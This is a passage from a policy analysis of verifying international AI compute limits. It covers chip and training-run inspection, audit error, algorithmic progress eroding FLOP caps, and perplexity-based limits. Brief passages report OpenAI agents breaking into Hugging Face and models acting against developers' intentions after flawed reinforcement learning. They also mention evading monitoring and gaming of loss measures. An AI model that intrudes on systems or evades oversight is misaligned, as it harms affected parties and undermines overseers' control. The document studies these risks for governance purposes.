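Many projects will be hard to classify. For example, a study of why a model makes false statements could make the model safer and more useful. Under Dean and Larsen's broad definition, that study would count against the capabilities allowance, so a company might drop it in favour of research with no safety value. But a looser definition would let the company describe much of its ordinary research as safety work.

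The random sample of 30 projects would help auditors notice this. If a tenth of the compute in the sampled category really went to capabilities research, a report would have about a 96% chance of including at least one such project. If the share were 2%, the chance would be about 45% for one report and higher over several. Auditors would still have to recognise the project from its description.

The publication rule in the AI Futures Project's August proposal would avoid much of this judgement, since auditors would mainly check whether the results were public. But a company might then keep its best code out of safety experiments to avoid revealing it, which would make the research less relevant to its real models. The group also suggested that auditors could estimate how much a company would gain from using its safety findings in its main models, and adjust the required share based on that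 estimate. This would protect trade secrets, but auditors would again have to make difficult judgements.

### What inspectors can check at each layer

Each limit calls for different evidence, and some kinds are much easier to collect than others.

| Limit | What inspectors can check | Feasibility |
|---|---|---|
| Large sites | Buildings, cooling equipment and power supply | Satellites are reliable above about 10 megawatts, or 10,000 H100-equivalents |
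| Chip stocks | Serial numbers, sales records and counts on site | Could begin immediately with physical access |
| Clusters | Cables and network traffic | Needs access to the site, but not to the owner's code |
| Training runs | Code, records and a repeat of part of the work | Needs computers that both sides trust |
| Use shares | Job logs, idle time and sampled projects | Needs new logs and auditors with wide access |

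Inspectors can check a stock of chips by visiting the data centre, counting them and installing cameras to make sure none leave. Scher and Thiergart also describe chips that prove their location remotely by how quickly they respond to servers in known places. This would spare owners the visits and might reveal only a chip's general location. But it requires new chips, or an extra processor beside each old one, and probably better security than chips have now.

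Inspectors can check declared training by repeating part of it. They choose a stretch of the run, start from the checkpoint saved at its beginning and train on the same data. If the result matches the developer's next checkpoint, the developer's account of that stretch is probably accurate. Repeating 1% of a 10^24 FLOP run would take about 2,800 chip-hours, or roughly a week on 16 H100s.

Re-running declared work takes little compute, but a developer will not hand its parameters and data to a rival country. The inspectors would need a data centre that both sides trusted not to leak them, which Scher and Thiergart call "a tall order". Of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared, seven include on-site inspectors and five include reports on compute use, but only three include re-running declared work.

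Electricity meters can help show whether supposedly idle chips are working. Distinguishing training from inference by power use is probably much harder. Scher and Thiergart think it might be feasible if inspectors had temporary access to the code, because they could then record how known jobs behave on the same chips.

*Recent work on AI workload verification*, an informal survey by David (in Somerville) (2026), concludes that the technical tools for verification are not ready, so a treaty to pause training today would probably mean shutting data centres down. Better tools would allow them to reopen. Koopmanschap and Barten regard shutdown as a dependable last resort, because an operator can cut power to every chip in a monitored building from one place.

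A government can audit its own companies more easily than another country's, because it can choose the auditor and order the companies to open their records. The AI Futures Project expects the United States and China to have more trouble agreeing on auditors, and thinks each might demand more access before believing the other's figures.

### How much error each limit can bear

Dean and Larsen do not consider basic logging robust enough to verify a slowdown, because a cap would give companies a strong reason to misreport. With additional auditing, they think the error could be as low as about 6%. They don't specify in their summary what the 6% is a percentage of, which makes a large difference.

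If the 6% error applies to all chip-hours, it comes to about 53 million of the 876 million that 100,000 H100-equivalents provide in a year. At half of peak 8-bit speed, those hours amount to 1.9 × 10^26 FLOP, enough for nearly 190 runs of 10^24 FLOP. If the error applies only to a 15% capabilities allowance, it is less than 1% of all chip-hours, but still enough for about 28 such runs.

A use-share limit would still work with the larger error, but it would be weaker. A company that reported 15% might actually be using 21%, in which case it would regain its old level of research compute after about 14 months instead of 19.

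Aguirre's run cap of 10^27 FLOP is also fairly safe at this scale, since the uncertain chip-hours add up to less than a fifth of one prohibited run. But for a larger owner with about 530,000 H100-equivalents, a 6% error over a year would be enough for a full run of 10^27 FLOP.

MIRI's run cap of 10^24 FLOP requires far greater precision. To rule out one prohibited run in a year's use of 100,000 H100-equivalents, auditors would have to account for all but about 0.03% of the chip-hours. Idle time alone is 7% in Dean and Larsen's example, so a small mistake in estimating it would exceed that margin. More frequent reports would be of limited help, because a developer could save a checkpoint and spread a run over many of them. A run completed within one two-week report would take up 0.8% of its chip-hours.

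Koopmanschap and Barten expect controls inside monitored facilities to keep working as the compute needed for a violation falls, because inspectors monitor each chip individually. That may be true of cameras and sensors on every machine, although they would cost more as the controls covered more owners. But the error in an audit of totals grows with the number of chips, while the size of a prohibited run stays the same. A treaty with a cap as low as MIRI's would therefore have to monitor individual chips in its declared facilities, and could use the yearly totals only to choose which facilities to examine more closely.

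## Keeping the limits in step as algorithms and chips improve

Even if auditors could account for every chip-hour, a limit fixed in FLOP would weaken over time, because developers keep learning to train better models with the same number of operations. Faster chips also weaken some limits. Negotiators therefore have to decide who may change the limits, and how quickly.

### How fast algorithms improve

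Algorithmic progress is any improvement in methods or data that lets developers reach the same ability with less compute. Researchers can't observe it directly, so they infer it by comparing models of different ages. Ho and colleagues did this in *Algorithmic progress in language models* (March 2024), using more than 200 results from 2012 to 2023 on how well models predicted standard collections of text. They fitted a formula that separated the effects of model size and amount of data from the effect of the year. They found that the compute needed for a given score halved about every eight months. That is roughly a threefold reduction a year, with a margin of error from about 1.8-fold to 5.3-fold.

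*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (December 2025), a later paper by Ho and colleagues, estimated the rate at about sixfold a year. Models outgrow most tests of ability within a few years, so the researchers combined many tests into one scale, linking them through models that had taken several. They then estimated how much less compute newer models needed to reach the same point on the scale. The two papers measured different things over different periods, so they do not show that progress has doubled in speed.

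But there are signs of a recent acceleration. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) analysed OpenAI's figures on how well 13 of its models predicted text from its codebase, and found that prediction error had fallen about seven times faster since February 2026 than in the previous four years. Larger training runs may explain part of this. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that OpenAI admits it tested the models on a small amount of data, and that Toby Ord has suggested the sudden change could be a measurement artefact.

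### What two years would do to the limits

The table shows how two years of progress would affect the draft treaty's cap of 10^24 FLOP and its cluster limit of 16 H100-equivalents.

| | At the start | After two years at threefold | After two years at sixfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original compute that a 10^24 FLOP run can match | 10^24 FLOP | 9 × 10^24 FLOP | 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP |
| Run cap needed to keep the same effect | 10^24 FLOP | 1.1 × 10^23 FLOP | 2.8 × 10^22 FLOP |
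| Time for 16 H100s to match an original 10^24 FLOP run | 2 years | 81 days | 20 days |
| Cluster limit needed to restore the two-year delay | 16 | 1.8 | 0.4 |

At the threefold rate, one Nvidia B200 would exceed the new cluster limit, and at the sixfold rate, one H100 would too. The treaty would then have to require registration of individual chips.

Lowering only the run cap would not solve this, so the two limits have to fall together. Sixteen undeclared chips could reach a cap of 1.1 × 10^23 FLOP in 81 days, and their owner would have much less reason to fear discovery than during a two-year run.

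Other limits weaken faster because they depend on chips as well as algorithms. The next table combines the two estimates of algorithmic progress with figures for hardware. Chip efficiency grows 1.65-fold a year in the forecast Kumar and Manning used, and Epoch AI found that world compute grew 2.6-fold in the year to November 2026.

| Limit that stays fixed | What weakens it | Yearly loosening at threefold | Yearly loosening at sixfold |
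|---|---|---|---|
| Run cap in FLOP | Algorithms | 3-fold | 6-fold |
| Cluster limit or stock ceiling in H100-equivalents | Algorithms | 3-fold | 6-fold |
| Ceiling on the number of chips | Algorithms and faster chips | 5-fold | 10-fold |
| Use-share limit | Algorithms and a growing stock of chips | 8-fold | 16-fold |

An agreement would slow some of this growth, so these figures are closer to an upper range than a forecast. They also treat algorithmic progress as equally useful at every scale, which it probably isn't. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, explains that many new methods help little in small training runs and much more in large ones. In an example with invented numbers, one method makes a run of 10^20 FLOP 1.1 times as efficient and a run of 10^25 FLOP four times as efficient. If this pattern is common, algorithmic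 progress would loosen Aguirre's cap of 10^27 FLOP faster than MIRI's lower cap. However, developers held below a low cap would start looking for methods that work well at that scale.

### Frontier models trained with less than 10^26 FLOP

In December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, disclosed that most Claude models released that year were trained with less than 10^26 FLOP, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). Co-founder Sam McCandlish said that these included some models that advanced the frontier and that outsiders had generally overestimated the compute involved. He also attributed much of the recent gain in capability to better algorithms, according to a Chinese news report, IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) points out that the totals include post-training.

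A ban on training runs above 10^26 FLOP would therefore have allowed most of these models. Aguirre's cap of 10^27 FLOP would let Anthropic train a model with more than ten times as much compute as most of them used, and with methods that are already better than those of a year ago. The cap now looks well above the frontier rather than just above it.

The disclosure also matters for the laws in California and New York, whose thresholds are 10^26 operations. McCandlish said a threshold that high could miss capable models, and that relying on it had left the Hugging Face incident outside regulation. OpenAI agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026. Since June, Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10^25 FLOP for large developers. It expects this to affect its own models more than most competitors', because it believes it trains more efficiently.

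Hidden chips are the larger worry for a treaty. At the speeds Scher and colleagues assume, 10,000 H100-equivalents could perform 10^26 FLOP in about four months, and investigators cannot rule out hidden facilities of that size. The forum user backslashN argued that this undermines Plan A, which would publish better algorithms on the assumption that inspectors can watch every cluster large enough to use them. Another user replied that secret projects would be easier than Plan A had assumed, so the pause could not last as long.

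A third user, Vladimir Nesov, was less pessimistic. Kaplan's statement covers most, but not all, of the year's Claude models, and Nesov guessed that the strongest had used about 3 × 10^26 FLOP. Even with new methods three times as efficient, matching that model would still take about 10^26 FLOP. These numbers are guesses, but the point behind them is sound: the figures give negotiators the compute needed for a good commercial model, and a dangerous one may need more.

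### Hooker's criticism of compute thresholds

Sara Hooker, then head of the research group Cohere For AI, argued in a 2024 essay that training compute was a poor guide to risk. Cohere's *The Limits of Thresholds* (2024), a policy paper based on that essay, argues that better data, fine-tuning and new model designs can all raise ability without a matching increase in compute. Risk also depends on how people use a model and what safety work its developer has done. A threshold may therefore burden harmless large models, miss dangerous small ones and encourage developers to game the count. Cohere, which develops AI models itself, recommended thresholds that change over time and measures other than compute.

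Its examples include Falcon 180B, which has 180 billion parameters but did worse than Llama-3 8B, which has 8 billion. The comparison is somewhat misleading because training compute also depends on the amount of training data. Falcon's developers trained it on about 3.5 trillion tokens, while Meta trained the smaller model on about 15 trillion. Falcon had 22 times as many parameters, but it used only about five times as much compute by the usual rule of six operations per parameter per token. A fivefold difference is still large enough to matter for a prohibition.

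MIRI accepts much of the criticism, including that gains after pre-training are hard to predict and that the accounting rules need work. One advantage of compute is that inspectors can measure it before a model exists. MIRI also argues that compute would track capability better if the agreement kept algorithms from improving. The scaling laws that link compute to prediction error assume fixed algorithms and data, so they could support firmer predictions under a lasting halt than they can now.

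Cohere also objected that existing models were unlikely to reach the thresholds, so regulators might overlook present risks. That objection is now outdated, because by April 2026 tens of models were close to the European threshold. Anthropic's figures support Hooker's central point, but it is a stronger argument against a fixed number than against compute limits in general, since a treaty can lower its numbers.

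### Tightening by schedule or by vote

A compute treaty could lower its limits automatically, much as START reduced its ceilings in three phases fixed at signing. It could divide its run cap and cluster limit by three each year, so governments would not have to renegotiate every time someone found a better training method.

The rate of progress to build into the schedule is hard to choose. If the schedule assumed threefold progress a year and the true rate were sixfold, the cap would be effectively eight times looser after three years. If the two rates were reversed, the cap would be eight times tighter, and developers would lose models that had been legal and safe. Measurements could correct the schedule each year, but the usual way of measuring progress depends on a steady supply of new models, which a strict treaty would cut off. Developers might also hide their best methods to make progress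 look slow.

A training limit that is cut on a schedule eventually reaches ordinary computing. Starting at 10^24 FLOP, it would fall to 10^22 in about four years if cut threefold each year, and in about two and a half if cut sixfold. A single H100 can perform 10^22 FLOP in 117 days. MIRI set its approval threshold at that level partly so that hobbyists would not cross it by accident. Below that level, inspectors would be looking for training runs that fit on one or two chips, so automatic tightening can keep the limits in step with progress for only a few years.

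The draft by Scher and colleagues instead has people adjust the limits, through emergency changes that last 30 days and council votes that the United States or China can veto. At the threefold rate, algorithms improve by only about 10% in 30 days, and at the sixfold rate by about 16%. The emergency power is therefore most useful after a sudden discovery, while gradual progress requires repeated votes.

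Deadlock would do less harm if scheduled cuts took effect unless both countries voted to stop them. That would make the agreement look more durable, but a government that disliked the cuts might leave, and either country is powerful enough that its departure would end the treaty.

### Restricting research on algorithms

If nobody found better algorithms, the limits would need little revision. Scher and colleagues would therefore ban research that advances AI towards superintelligence or makes the agreement harder to verify. They describe the ban as narrowly targeted, though it may eventually cover more fields. Verification would rely partly on whistleblowers and interviews with researchers, because research leaves much less physical evidence than a data centre does.

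The approved list of training methods supports this ban. MIRI expects the list to allow algorithms that existed before the agreement, so finding a newer one in a monitored run would alert inspectors to illegal research. But MIRI describes its thresholds as two gambles. The first is that nobody can train superintelligence with 10^24 FLOP and the methods available when the agreement begins. The second is that nobody can do it with 10^22 FLOP, the level below which runs are not monitored, even after secret research.

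One objection is that much of this research is useful and harmless. A method that makes training cheaper can help a hospital build a better diagnostic tool, but the draft would have to forbid that method if it also helped frontier models. The ban would also become harder to enforce as AI improved. A company can interview its staff about their work, but an AI agent on a private computer could test new methods without any researcher taking part. MIRI acknowledges that widely available AI capable of such research would make the restrictions harder to verify.

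Limiting the compute available for experiments would avoid some of these problems, because inspectors could count chip-hours without judging ideas. Tadepalli argues for this by citing Anthropic's recent acceleration. The evaluator METR estimated that AI accounted for 80% of that acceleration, but Tadepalli puts the share below 50% after allowing for growth in the company's research compute. If compute contributes that much, restricting it should noticeably slow algorithmic progress.

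Plan A takes the opposite approach by making developers publish their research. Governments would then know how fast algorithms were improving and could adjust their limits accordingly. But a hidden project would receive the same improvements as everyone else without paying for any of the experiments.

### Limiting results instead of compute

Drafters could also avoid the drift by limiting what a model can do, whatever compute it took to train. In November 2026, OpenAI called for common limits on AI development, and its chief scientist proposed a yardstick for them. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, recommends perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text it has not seen:

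perplexity = exp(−average of ln *p*)

Here *p* is the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next. If it gave every correct token a probability of one in eight, its perplexity is 8, as if it were choosing among eight equally likely options. A better model has a lower perplexity. Researchers often use the logarithm of perplexity, which they call pre-training loss.

Developers would agree not to go below a certain perplexity until they could understand and monitor AI well enough to meet a stated milestone. More efficient pre-training would loosen a run cap but not this limit. Developers could also measure perplexity at each checkpoint and stop training as they approached the limit, which partly answers the objection that a model's abilities become known only after training.

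Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, welcomed the idea and published Anthropic's loss figures, but raised three objections. The most serious is that pre-training loss does not measure what a model gains from reinforcement learning. 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese report, gives the figures behind this objection, with general capability scores that Anthropic calculated.

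| OpenAI model | Pre-training loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Almost the same as o1's | 127 |
| o1 | Almost the same as GPT-4o's | 142.5 |
| GPT-4.5 | Lower than o3's | 137 |
| o3 | Higher than GPT-4.5's | 149 |

A limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before o3, although o3 was more capable. Mowshowitz observes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, had similar scores on OpenAI's graph, so nearly all the company's progress between them came from post-training and reasoning. A perplexity limit at GPT-4's level could also have allowed most of that progress. It would have had much more effect in 2026, when pre-training began improving quickly again.

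Kaplan also expects such a limit to push developers towards more reinforcement learning, which could make models more likely to act against their developers' intentions. Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement learning environments, and found evidence that flawed ones had contributed to recent incidents. Anthropic is also concerned that laboratories would use the waiting time to find better training methods (Lorica, 2026, *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*).

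The remaining objection is that developers can make a model's loss look worse while barely reducing its capabilities. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, give the extreme example of a model that never writes the letter Z, which would have infinite perplexity on ordinary text but could still be extremely capable. Auditors would notice this, but they might find it hard to distinguish an unusual way of dividing text into tokens, or a different training objective, from honest engineering. They could read the code and data, then briefly train the model further to reveal any abilities the developer had hidden.

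Larsen and colleagues still favour a perplexity limit as one part of a wider scheme. They think outsiders could fairly easily create a shared test for all companies, and that developers could later amend the standard to cover what it missed. But they also think it plausible that existing pre-trained models are already good enough for post-training alone to produce a superhuman AI researcher, in which case the limit might come too late.

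Kaplan would add measures of a finished model's overall ability, its ability to evade monitoring and how much it speeds up AI research. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes tracking how much AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee AI agents and how companies allocate compute. These measures relate more directly than perplexity to the dangers governments care about, but they are harder to turn into one number that two rivals would accept.

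All of them also require more access than counting chips does. To check perplexity, inspectors have to run the model on text its developer has never seen, and to check for gaming they also need the training code. Rival governments would have to run these tests on computers that both sides trust, as they would when re-running declared training.
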